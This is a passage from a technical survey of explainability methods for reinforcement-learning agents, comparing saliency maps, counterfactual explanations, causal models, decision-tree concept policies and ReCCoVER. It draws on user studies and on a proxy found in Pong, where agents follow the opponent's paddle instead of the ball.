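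Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a spurious model, people who saw only its predictions gave a median of 4. People who saw saliency maps were more cautious, giving a median of 3 whether or not the researchers had warned them about spurious signals. The only group to reject the model, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-specified concept. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown signals.

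Some proxies should be easier to detect in game-playing agents than in these classifiers. The Amidar score, for example, is always on the screen, so the user doesn't need to find a special image that contains it. But other proxies don't correspond to any group of pixels, such as running to the right, which the coin-game agents had learned to do. A saliency map of such an agent would presumably highlight the obstacles it has to jump over, and those would be just as salient for an agent that had learned to pursue the coin.

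### Recent evaluations on agents

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people recognise an agent's goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing lives quickly. Each of 100 participants saw explanations of four decisions per method and picked the agent's goal from these four. Participants were right 22.5% of the time with SARFA saliency maps, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With the best method, a video of the agent acting in a similar situation, they were right 53.0% of the time.

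Among people who saw saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. For the agent trying to lose lives, the most common answer was that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a map helps only if the features the network relies on for a goal are the ones the viewer considers important. The viewer sees that an object matters but has to guess why, and may guess wrong. A map of one frame also contains little information about a long-term goal, so identifying the goal was a harder test than spotting a planted pixel. Participants were generally overconfident, and their accuracy did not correlate with how easy they found an explanation to use.

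Other researchers are trying to make evaluation less dependent on human judgement. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how saliency changes during training, whereas earlier work mostly inspected individual maps by eye. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) scores an explanation by how well a language model can use it to predict the agent's action in a new state. Its benchmark treats Shapley-based attributions as useful but possibly noisy evidence, and its verification step relies only on methods that check their results by running the agent. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes giving a language model the explanations and measuring how well it repairs a faulty agent, but the paper has no results yet.

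Maier and colleagues built a differentiable version of the Atari console whose every internal step is known, so that researchers can check attributions against the true mechanism. It reproduces all 64 supported games exactly. However, only the console's mechanism is known, so a method that correctly traces a pixel to a byte of memory could still be wrong about a trained policy.

The most direct attempt to measure causal confusion by attribution is for robots that follow written instructions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blur random sets of image patches many times and record the squared change δ in the robot's action each time. The score of patch i is

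Sᵢ = Σ δₖ(1 − mₖᵢ) / (N(1 − p)),

where N is the number of random masks, mₖᵢ is 0 if mask k blurs patch i and 1 if it does not, and p is the chance that a patch stays clear. This is roughly the average change in action when patch i is blurred. A patch that the policy ignores still gets a positive score, because other patches are blurred at the same time, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

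The researchers then divide the image into the robot itself, the objects and surfaces that the task needs, and everything else, such as wall colours and reflections. This division gives their measure of confusion the knowledge of the task it needs. The measure is the share of the highest-scoring patches that fall in the last group, and they report that it predicts how well a policy copes with new conditions. It works only for proxies that occupy a separate region of the image. A robot that reaches for an object's usual position, whatever the instruction, may well have its highest scores on the object and the gripper, and so would appear free of confusion.

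## Counterfactual and causal-model explanations, and what people learn from them

A saliency map can mark a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man as important without showing whether the agent is chasing or avoiding it. A counterfactual explanation can show which by changing the picture until the agent would act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that doesn't take the shortest path to a pill in the corner. In the altered picture, the ghost is gone and the agent takes that path, so it was probably avoiding the ghost.

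For the car that brakes only when its brake light is on, the ideal counterfactual to a frame where it brakes would be the same road with the light off, where it doesn't brake.

### How to generate a counterfactual state

For a state s in which the agent takes action a, a counterfactual explanation gives the closest state s′ in which it would take some other action a′. Adjusting pixels until the action changes works badly, because changes too small to see can switch a network's output. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tried an existing method on Atari frames and got either the original frame or one covered in "snow".

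Their own method works on compressed descriptions of the frame. The agent's network turns each frame into 256 numbers and computes its action probabilities from them. Using frames from the agent's own play, the researchers train three more components:

- An encoder E compresses the frame to 16 numbers. Another network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and training adjusts E to make the prediction as uncertain as possible.
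- A generator G redraws the frame from E's 16 numbers and the action probabilities. E has removed the information about the action, so G must get it from the probabilities.
- A Wasserstein autoencoder translates the agent's 256 numbers into a point w in a smoother space, where small moves tend to give realistic results.

To explain a decision, the method starts at the frame's own point w₀ and adjusts w to minimise

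‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(w, a′)),

where π(w, a′) is the probability of a′ at w. The first term keeps w close to the original, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely. G then draws the counterfactual frame from E's description of the original and the new action probabilities.

The generated frames look realistic mainly because G has learned from real ones, but small objects such as shots sometimes disappeared, and one Seaquest frame had two submarines, which never happened in the training data. Saulières reproduces an example in which Ms. Pac-Man herself is missing. Thirty people rated Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). The generated frames averaged 4.00 and the real ones 4.97.

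Huber and colleagues use a simpler method. They sort frames by the action the agent took and train a generator to translate a frame from one group to another, much as other networks turn pictures of horses into zebras. Training pushes the generator to satisfy three conditions. A second network should be unable to tell its pictures from real frames, a classifier trained on the agent's choices should assign them to a′, and translating a picture back should recover the original. The last condition minimises

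‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁,

which discourages unnecessary changes.

Neither method checks its finished pictures on the agent during training. Huber and colleagues ran this check afterwards and found that their pictures produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for Olson and colleagues' method. The agents had five or six actions, so the lower figures are close to what random choice would give. The test may be somewhat harsh, because these agents look at four recent frames and the researchers filled all four with the same picture, which removes motion. Still, a viewer can't be sure that the agent would act as the caption states.

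### Cause and proxy change together

In the toy problem, the policy that copies S chooses action 1 when C = S = 1. The closest state in which it chooses action 0 has C = 1 and S = 0, and seeing that state would reveal the proxy. But at q = 1 this state never occurs in training, so a generator that has learned what real states look like would set both features to 0. It would do the same for the policy that copies C, so the explanation could not distinguish the two policies.

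At q = 0.95 the revealing state occurs, but C is also 0 in 95% of the training states where the policy that copies S chooses action 0. A preference for small changes might still lead a method to the right answer. Olson and colleagues' method has a further problem because C also predicts the action 95% of the time. Training pushes the encoder to remove C along with S, and the generator must then redraw C from the action probabilities, so C changes whenever S does. With Huber and colleagues' method, the classifier may learn to recognise the agent's actions from C. The generator can then get the desired classification by changing C, whether or not the agent's action would change.

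The coin game has the same problem. The original levels always place the coin at the right-hand end, so a generator trained on them has no examples for producing a picture of the agent ignoring a coin behind it. Mistakes like the second submarine do produce combinations that never occur in play, but nobody controls which ones. A counterfactual picture in which several things have changed is better treated as a source of hypotheses. Researchers can test these by changing one feature at a time and running the policy, as ReCCoVER does with named features.

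### Can people find the faulty agent?

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people who were not experts in machine learning to compare two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal scores. One agent could not see its own ship, because the researchers had masked that part of the screen throughout its training. Participants watched a video of each agent and guessed which one was malfunctioning. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and guessed again. Half the participants saw generated counterfactuals. The others saw the most similar real frame, from 25 million steps of play, in which the agent took a different action.

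| Explanation | Right agent, video only | Right agent, after explanations | Named the flaw, after explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated states | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody in either group had named the flaw from the videos alone. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and participants found them confusing.

The result for generated states is impressive, but the flaw was that the agent could not see its own ship. The ship never moved in the blind agent's counterfactuals, so viewers only had to notice which of four named objects stayed still. With a causally confused agent, they would have to work out which of several changing objects mattered. The researchers also trained the blind agent's generator with a stronger setting than they used for most agents, to make the changes easier to see. The two sets of pictures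 may therefore have differed for reasons other than the flaw.

Huber and colleagues tested the same two agents and found that only 17% and 18% of the pictures from Olson and colleagues' method led the agent to take the intended action. Participants had evidently reached the right answer from pictures that were mostly not true counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues suggest that the method was sufficient for this task because it is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged.

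Their own study used a harder task. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. The first was rewarded with the game's usual points, which are highest for eating blue ghosts, the second for eating power pills, and the third for staying alive. Participants saw five decisions by each agent and picked the objects most important to its strategy, earning up to one point per agent. The average score was 0.8 out of 3 among 30 people who saw no explanations, 1.18 among 28 who saw counterfactuals from Olson and colleagues' method, and 1.65 among 23 who saw counterfactuals from the new method. The last group scored significantly higher than each of the other two.

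Each group started with 30 people. The researchers excluded anyone who never looked at the counterfactuals, which could only remove people from the group given them. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the people left in that group were more attentive.

Participants also chose which agent should play on their behalf, either to score points or to survive. The counterfactuals made no significant difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing requires knowledge of the game as well as the agent. An aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts, though people often assume that an agent that lives longer will score more. Participants could therefore learn what an agent relied on without learning whether that suited the task.

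Neither study included an agent that had learned a proxy. Greydanus and colleagues' planted-pixel experiment did, but it tested saliency maps.

### Explaining a failure by changing the actions

A counterfactual state may be of little practical use if the agent could never have reached it. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, give the example of a car that crashed but would have been safe in either neighbouring lane. Another vehicle blocked the left lane, so the car could have avoided the crash only by moving right.

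Their method takes the agent's last few steps before a failure, replays them in a simulator with different actions, and keeps only the action sequences that avoid the failure. An evolutionary algorithm then looks for sequences that change few actions, change them only slightly, leave the earlier ones unchanged, and still work when chance events turn out differently. In a highway simulation, the method found a successful sequence for 89% of 247 crashes, compared with 53% for the best alternative method.

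Sixty people then studied ten crashes with explanations and answered questions about nine new crashes without them. One group's explanations had included both the action to change and what to do instead, while the other group's had included only the action. The first group identified the faulty action in 42.59% of cases and a correct alternative in 17.03%, compared with 42.22% and 18.5% for the second group. But the first group was significantly more confident that it understood the agent, which Gajcin and Dusparic describe as a worrying sign of false confidence.

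Even a perfect answer from this method would not diagnose causal confusion. After a crash, the search uses only the recorded actions and the simulator, not the policy. If the confused car hits a pedestrian, the method can show that braking a second earlier would have prevented the collision. It would give the same answer for a car that detected the pedestrian but reacted too slowly. The answer is useful evidence of what the task required, but it does not explain why the policy failed to do it.

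RACCER, a method in Gajcin's (2025) *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, searches for counterfactual states only among those the agent can reach, so every state it returns is possible. It favors states that are a few actions away, likely under the agent's own policy, and reliably reachable despite chance events. Only 32% of the states from Huber and colleagues' generator were possible in a grid game, and 50% in a farming simulation, though all were possible in two other tasks. RACCER also runs the agent's policy on each candidate to ensure that the action changes. However, one version could take an hour to find a single counterfactual in the driving and farming tasks, and faster versions still took about eight minutes in the driving task.

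In a study with 121 participants, those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's next action correctly 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for those who saw explanations from Huber and colleagues' method, a statistically significant difference. Participants also chose between two agents, one of which had learned to avoid a penalized action. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 53.17% of the time with RACCER and 58.62% with the other method, but this difference was not significant.

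Restricting the search for counterfactuals to reachable states does not separate a proxy from a task cause if the two agree in all of those states. If they disagree in some, preferring states that the policy is likely to reach makes the disagreements harder to find.

Gajcin also developed semifactual explanations, which show a different state in which the agent would still act the same way. These seem well suited to showing that an agent ignores a task cause. For the confused car, a semifactual could add a pedestrian to an empty road and show that the car still doesn't brake. But in a study with 90 participants, people did not predict an agent's actions significantly better with the new method than with one adapted from supervised learning.

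### Reasons drawn from a causal model

Another approach explains an action by its expected consequences. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, start with a causal graph that a person draws. Their graph for a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II has nine variables, such as the number of supply depots, and four actions. Each arrow shows that one variable affects another when the agent takes a particular action. The researchers then fit an equation to each relationship, using data recorded while the agent trains.

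To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward and reports the start and end of the chain. The resulting explanation is that the agent built the depot to have more depots, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. To explain why it didn't build barracks, the program also works out when barracks would have been the better choice. In the paper's example, barracks would have been better if the agent had three depots, but it had one.

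The researchers tested these explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched five clips of the agent playing and then predicted its next action in eight new ones, scoring 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know". The average was 10.90 out of 16 with causal explanations, 8.97 with explanations that only listed relevant variables, and 8.53 with none. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The causal explanations led to significantly higher scores than both alternatives but had no significant effect on trust.

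Better predictions don't show that the explanations describe how the policy decides. In the toy problem, a correct causal model includes the fact that the reward is 1 when the action equals C. If the agent chooses action 1 when C = S = 1, the explanation from this model is that C is 1 and matching it earns a reward. That is a good reason for the action, but it isn't why the policy chose it, because the policy copies S. Similarly, suppose a human driver starts to brake for a pedestrian and then hands control to the confused car, which keeps braking because the light is on. The explanation from a causal model would be that braking slows the car and prevents a collision. This is true, but it makes the car look sensible when it is only responding to the light.

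The design of Madumal and colleagues does not prevent this. They set out to explain behaviour from knowledge of how actions affect the environment, and their explanations use the graph, the equations and the current state without examining the policy's network. They check whether the model can predict the agent's actions, assuming that the agent is trying to follow the best policy. In StarCraft II, the most accurate version was right 94.7% of the time. Such a test would reveal a large mismatch but might miss an agent's reliance on a proxy that rarely fails. At q = 0.95, assuming that the agent matches C would correctly predict 95% of the actions of the policy that copies S. The human study has the same limitation because its test clips came from the same kind of play as the explanations.

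In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) instead learn the graph from data. They draw an arrow from one variable to another if the first still helps to predict the second once all the other inputs are known. If two inputs always agree, neither improves the prediction once the other is known, so the test can drop both, as happened to the true causes in de Haan and colleagues' MountainCar test. In an environment that Yu and colleagues built with misleading correlations, their full method recovered 99.3% of the causal relationships correctly, compared with 90.0% for a version that used only a neural network's attention weights. This is good evidence that the method can keep spurious links out of the world model, but the policy may still use them.

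In one experiment, Yu and colleagues fit their model to a lunar lander's policy after training. They could not determine from the data what causes the lander to come to rest, so none of the explanations include that outcome. They conclude that coming to rest is not an important factor in the policy's decisions, but a gap in the model of the environment is weak evidence about what influences those decisions.

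In another experiment, on a StarCraft II task called Build-Marine, the policy learns partly from experience that the causal model simulates. Yu and colleagues argue that this makes the model's explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. Training on simulated experience does tie the policy more closely to the model, because the policy can learn the model's mistakes. But the policy is still a separate network, and it can learn a proxy from accurate simulations just as it can from real experience. The paper doesn't test how the policy responds when a proxy is changed, and it has no user study.

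The Build-Marine model also had no link between the number of workers and the amount of money, although human players know that more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues attribute the missing link to the agent exploring too little. A causal model learned from an agent's own experience can therefore miss the same facts about the task that the agent misses, and in this case people needed to know the game to notice the omission.

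## Policies built from named concepts, and the fault found in Pong

An explanation based on a causal model of a game can give a good reason for an action even when the policy chose that action for a bad reason. This can't happen if the policy itself is simple enough to read. When an agent chooses its actions by a short series of tests on named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, those tests are the basis for its decisions. Researchers used concept policies of this kind to find a previously unnoticed proxy in Pong, one of the simplest Atari games.

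### From the screen to a decision tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). A concept bottleneck is a stage at which all the information from the screen must take the form of named quantities. Building such an agent and reading its decisions takes five steps:

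1. A program finds the objects in each frame and lists their properties, including type, size, colour, and present and previous position.
2. Fixed functions turn these properties into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. PPO trains a small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, to choose actions from these numbers.
4. An algorithm called VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, which means that it trains the tree to make the same choices. It works like DAgger, with the network as the expert, but gives more weight to states in which a bad action would be costly.
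5. To explain an action, a person follows the tests from the top of the tree down to that action.

In a skiing game, for example, one path leads to the action "right" because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Anyone who knows that skiers must pass between the flags can see that this reason is sensible.

### A tree that compared the two paddles

In Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down to hit a ball past an opponent on the left. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21. SCoBots averaged 17.2, compared with 16.4 for deep agents, which learn from pixels, and 14.6 for a human baseline, so the scores did not reveal a fault.

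In the state that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the decision tree's path to the action depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and very little on the ball. They found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. To measure the link, they let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation was 99.6%, and the rank correlation was 99.5%.

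An agent that lines up with the opponent is therefore almost always close to the ball's height too. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent may be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen. They did not test this, and their SCoBots took object positions from the game's memory, so it isn't clear that the flicker affected the agents.

Judging whether this reliance is a mistake requires knowledge of Pong as well as the tree, since a good player might watch the opponent to aim away from it. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a good policy needs only the positions of the ball and the agent's own paddle, because the opponent always follows the same fixed rule.

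Importance maps, also called saliency maps, had not revealed the fault. For deep agents trained with PPO and DQN, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, suggesting that the agents were trying to send the ball past the opponent. The opponent's paddle did matter, as the maps showed, but the agents were not following that strategy.

### Hiding the opponent and holding it still

The tree describes only the agent that uses it. A deep agent is a different network with different inputs, and it could have learned to follow the ball. To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. SCoBots and deep agents that had trained on the original game both fell to random-level play.

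This test has a weakness. A deep agent has never encountered a frame with only one paddle, so the unfamiliar input alone might explain its failure. The tree has a similar problem, since it still needs a value for the missing paddle's position.

A second variant keeps the opponent visible but holds it still while the ball travels towards the agent. Blüml and colleagues explain that their program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. According to Delfosse and colleagues, who describe the variant in the HackAtari paper, memory cells 21 and 50 both hold the opponent's position, but the game immediately overwrites any change to cell 50, so only cell 21 controls the paddle.

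Every frame in this variant contains the usual three objects, and only their combination is new. The opponent's paddle cannot affect a ball already moving toward the agent, so the agent's paddle should go to the same place as before. If anything, the game should be slightly easier, because the opponent has not been tracking the ball and starts from a worse position when the agent returns it. If the agent's score drops anyway, the opponent's position must have influenced its actions.

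In the HackAtari tests, a PPO agent's score dropped from 16.0 in the original game to −12.6 in the variant, while random play scored −20.1. A PPO agent trained on the variant reached 18.1, so the first agent's failure came from its training on the original. The human players lost heavily in both versions, scoring −13.7 in the original and −12.2 in the variant, so their scores are weak evidence of the variant's difficulty.

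Blüml and colleagues later tested more agents, including C51, i-DQN and M-DQN, which are variants of DQN. The last row covers two PPO agents whose input showed the objects without the background.

| Agent | Original Pong | Opponent held still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, background removed (two versions) | 18 and 19 | 12 and 12 |

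Five of the six ordinary deep agents went from winning to losing badly. IMPALA's small drop is within the margin of error. The two agents without a background still won comfortably, though they could see the opponent as well as the others. The correlation in Pong therefore makes the proxy easy to learn, but some agents rely on it much less than others, and the reason can't be determined from the scores.

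The scores also don't show that the failing agents ignored the ball. The paddle is 16 pixels high and can move over a range of 156 pixels. An agent that aimed halfway between the ball's height and the opponent's would miss whenever the ball and the opponent were more than about 16 pixels apart in height, which rarely happens in the original game but often would with a motionless opponent. Recording the position of the agent's paddle as well as the score would help distinguish partial from complete reliance on the opponent's position.

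### Removing the opponent from the inputs

Once the fault was known, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots. These scored 17.5 in the original game, about the same as before, which confirms that a player can win without watching the opponent. They also played well when the opponent was invisible, because it was no longer among their inputs.

The researchers also tried adding a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height, and report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. In the original game, following the ball and following the opponent earn nearly the same reward, but the extra reward directly favours following the ball. It also makes learning faster, since a beginner hits a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

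Both repairs depended on someone knowing which objects matter. For each game, the researchers chose by hand which properties, relations and actions to keep. They removed colour in Pong, for example, but noted that an agent in Ms. Pac-Man needs it to tell dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones.

### Programs that a person can edit

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which also trains a tree to imitate a neural network, then turns the tree into a short Python program. No person has to choose the relations, because the tree can use every object coordinate and the difference between every pair of coordinates.

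The differences matter because an ordinary decision tree compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold. Such a tree would need many tests on the height of each object to determine whether the paddle is above the ball, but a single test on the difference in their heights is enough. In the Atari games, no tree without these differences came close to the network's score, even with many tests.

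However, the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of coordinates. Seaquest has 172 coordinates and therefore 14,706 pairs. Many coordinates never change, such as the horizontal position of a Pong paddle, and the method drops these first. In Seaquest, this leaves 54 coordinates and 1,431 pairs.

One of the resulting Pong programs has six conditions and scores 15.5. Most of the conditions concern the ball, including its height relative to the agent's paddle. But when the ball is towards the opponent's side, one condition uses the opponent's height to determine which way the paddle moves. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in that condition. Without retraining, the edited program did as well as before in the original game and no longer lost points when the opponent stood still.

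This edit is stronger evidence than a drop in score alone because everything else in the program stayed the same, so the single condition must have caused the failure. The edit also shows that a policy can use the ball most of the time and still fail because of a proxy. When the researchers ranked the features by importance for a Pong program of similar size, the distance between paddle and ball came first. Someone who saw only the top of that ranking would have concluded that the program was sound.

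In a study by Kohler and colleagues, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated four kinds of readable policy for Pong and gave the researchers' own kind the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust. Participants were told that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and they were not asked to find the dependence on the opponent. The ratings therefore measure how readable the policies look, which may differ from how well people can find faults in them.

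### Whose decision basis is it?

When the tree or program itself plays the game, its tests show exactly how it decides, but they can be wrong as an explanation of the network it imitates. VIPER and INTERPRETER collect their examples from the ordinary game, where the ball and the opponent move together, so the tree might test either one, regardless of which the network uses.

Kohler and colleagues illustrate this with a policy whose real rule is known. In a simulation of maize farming, a human expert's rule applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The distilled program reproduced the expert's actions with 100% accuracy, but its conditions compare the amount of nitrogen with grain weight, biomass and the number of days. Those quantities change predictably as the crop grows, so they can indicate how much time has passed. Kohler and colleagues present the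 program as an interpretation of the expert's rule, and an agronomist confirmed that the features make sense. However, someone who relied on the program would wrongly conclude that the expert checks the biomass.

A similar substitution could have happened in Pong. The first tree compared the two paddles, but that the deep agents did the same was only a hypothesis. This hypothesis was still valuable because nobody had previously suspected that the agents might rely on the opponent's paddle.

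### What readable policies cost

The main drawback is that somebody has to choose the concepts, and an agent cannot act on a quantity missing from its inputs. Kohler and colleagues give the example of the oxygen gauge in Seaquest, and Delfosse and colleagues that of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which a list of moving objects leaves out. A missing concept also limits diagnosis. If a deep agent relies on a pattern in the background, a tree that receives only objects cannot use that pattern and so cannot reveal it.

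Newer work tries to reduce this effort. *CDE* (2025) uses object outlines as its concepts, so people don't have to define new ones for each environment, and it treats the labels from a vision-language model as noisy hints. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to choose the concepts. It trains networks to recognise the concepts in images, and the networks were at least 95% accurate for every concept in Pong and two other environments.

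Accurate recognition matters because the SCoBots in the main experiments read objects from the game's memory, which gave them a nearly perfect view. When the researchers made the extractor miss 5% of objects and added random errors of about three pixels to positions, agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. However, they tested neural networks that used the named relations, not the final trees, where a small error can push a value across a threshold and change the action.

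Converting a network into a tree can also make the agent perform worse. Without precomputed relations, SCoBots' trees did worse in six of nine games, while neural networks with the same inputs did clearly worse in only one, because a network can compute the relations itself. Kohler and colleagues' programs, with up to 64 nodes, could not match the original networks in Tennis or on the simulated walking robots Hopper and Walker2d. Larger trees may be more accurate, but they are harder to read. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) observe that trees extracted from networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably, and study how to prune them after extraction.

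Even a small tree is unreadable if its inputs have no clear meaning. Qian and colleagues' trees use compressed features with names such as x₆ and x₉, and a language model writes an explanation of the policy. Kohler and colleagues warn that explanations from an earlier method of this kind may come from what the language model already knows about the game. In Pong, that knowledge would suggest that the agent follows the ball.

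Researchers can change a concept to check whether it affects an agent's action. *Prism* (2026) tested an agent that plays the board game Go by replacing the concept assigned to each of 500 positions with five alternatives and counting how often the move changed. In a separate test, it replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever a chosen concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4% of positions, this cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. The second test mainly shows that good moves matter in those positions, because random moves would lower the win rate just as much whether the concept was a task cause or a proxy.

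Naming the objects does not separate a cause from a proxy, as Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*. Their tool, COMET, uses about 8,000 steps of human play to search for equations that describe how each value in a game's memory changes. In Pong, it made a mistake similar to the agents'. The opponent moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above, but COMET's equation sets the opponent's speed equal to the ball's vertical speed, which is simpler and fits the vast majority of steps. Dillies and colleagues propose to correct such errors by changing the ball's speed directly and checking whether the opponent's movement follows the equation.

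## ReCCoVER, a method that tests an agent feature by feature

Someone found the fault in Pong by reading a decision tree, noticing an odd comparison and knowing enough about the game to test it. ReCCoVER (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) makes such tests systematic. It changes one named feature of an agent's situation at a time and compares the agent with policies trained without some of the features. Earlier feature-attribution methods showed which features had contributed to a decision. Gajcin and Dusparic also wanted to know whether relying on those features was a mistake, and which ones the agent should use instead.

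The method needs a state made up of named quantities, such as a taxi's position, and a simulator in which researchers can set any of them. It also needs the agent's value function V(s), which estimates the return the agent will collect from state s onwards.

### Choosing where to test

Testing an agent in every state would take too long, so ReCCoVER tests only critical states, which Gajcin and Dusparic define as local maxima of the value function:

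V(s) > V(s′) for every state s′ that a single action can lead to.

A taxi that has reached its passenger's destination is in such a state, since it is about to earn the points for a delivery. Every neighbouring state has a lower value because the taxi has either already earned those points or driven away and delayed them.

The criterion comes from Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, who also look for local minima, which ReCCoVER leaves out. If we ignore chance and the discounting of later rewards, then V(s) = r + V(s′), where r is the reward for the agent's next action and s′ is the state it leads to. V(s) can therefore exceed V(s′) only if r is positive. This means ReCCoVER tests states where the agent is about to gain something and skips states where the best it can do is avoid a loss. Gajcin and Dusparic justify the focus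 on critical states with the example of a self-driving car close to a collision, but a car usually earns no reward for braking in time, so their formula would tend to miss that state.

Other definitions would include it. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects after taking action a in state s, the maximum and the average run over all actions, and t is a threshold. Suppose braking is worth 10 and driving on is worth −90. The average is −40, so the state scores 50. An alternative by Amir and Amir, which *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) sets beside this one, subtracts the worst action's value from the best, which gives 100.

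All of these definitions use the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong if the agent is confused. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car that has not learned that stopping at a red light matters, so the red light never appears among its critical states. People don't easily notice such a gap. In their study with 72 participants, people who saw a Pong player's critical states with an important one missing did not trust the player significantly less than people who saw a correct set. People who saw the player make a wrong move did trust it significantly less.

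The coin-game agent is a likely example of this problem. Its value estimate peaked next to the end wall whether or not there was a coin, so ReCCoVER would probably test it there. If the researchers then moved the coin to the far end of the level, no policy could reach it within a few steps, and the test would reveal nothing.

### Forcing one feature at a time

For each critical state, ReCCoVER makes copies in which one feature f has a new value v, written do(f → v; s). With N features that can each take M values, there are up to N × M copies. To reduce the number, the method keeps only copies that are novel to the agent. It records the agent's play, counts how often each state s occurs, and computes

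novelty(s) = 1/√n(s),

where n(s) is the count. A state that never occurs gets a novelty of 1. Gajcin and Dusparic kept states with a novelty above 0.9. A state that occurs twice has a novelty of about 0.71, so in practice they kept only states that the agent had met once or never. These are the states in which a correlation from training is most likely to be broken.

ReCCoVER then starts the agent in each remaining copy, lets it act for k steps and records its return.

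### Why the method needs a second policy

An agent may get a low return in a changed state only because the change made the task impossible, for example by moving a goal somewhere the agent cannot reach. ReCCoVER distinguishes this case from causal confusion by testing policies that use fewer features in the same changed state, because if one of them does well, the task was possible.

A single network provides all of these policies, one for each mask, as in de Haan and colleagues' method for imitation. But it learns from reward, and in each episode it updates itself only on steps that it recorded under that episode's mask. ReCCoVER reports causal confusion in a changed environment A if some subset of features G′ satisfies

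Rₖ(A, π) ≪ Rₖ(A, π_G′),

where Rₖ is the return over k steps, π is the agent and π_G′ is the policy that sees only G′. The paper gives no general threshold for "much less than". It assumes tasks in which failure brings a large negative reward, so the difference is easy to see.

In the toy problem, when ReCCoVER forces C to 0 in the state C = S = 1, the agent that copies S still chooses 1. The right action is now 0, so the agent earns nothing. A policy trained without S had to learn to copy C, so it earns 1, and ReCCoVER flags the state. If no action earned a reward, both policies would earn 0 and ReCCoVER would not flag the state. An agent that copies C would earn 1 after either feature was forced, so no comparison policy could beat it.

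This works even at q = 1, because with S hidden the comparison policy can learn only from C. The comparison also uses the task's reward, which attribution methods do not. A flag is therefore evidence that the agent failed after the change and that another policy would have done better.

But a comparison policy can be confused too. Suppose a second proxy, T, also equals C throughout training. A policy trained without S may copy T. If it does, it fails along with the agent when we force C to 0, and ReCCoVER cannot distinguish this from an impossible task. Only a policy given neither proxy would expose the fault. The drone controller that switched from its last command to its measured velocity had a pair of proxies like this.

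### A taxi that judges by the passenger

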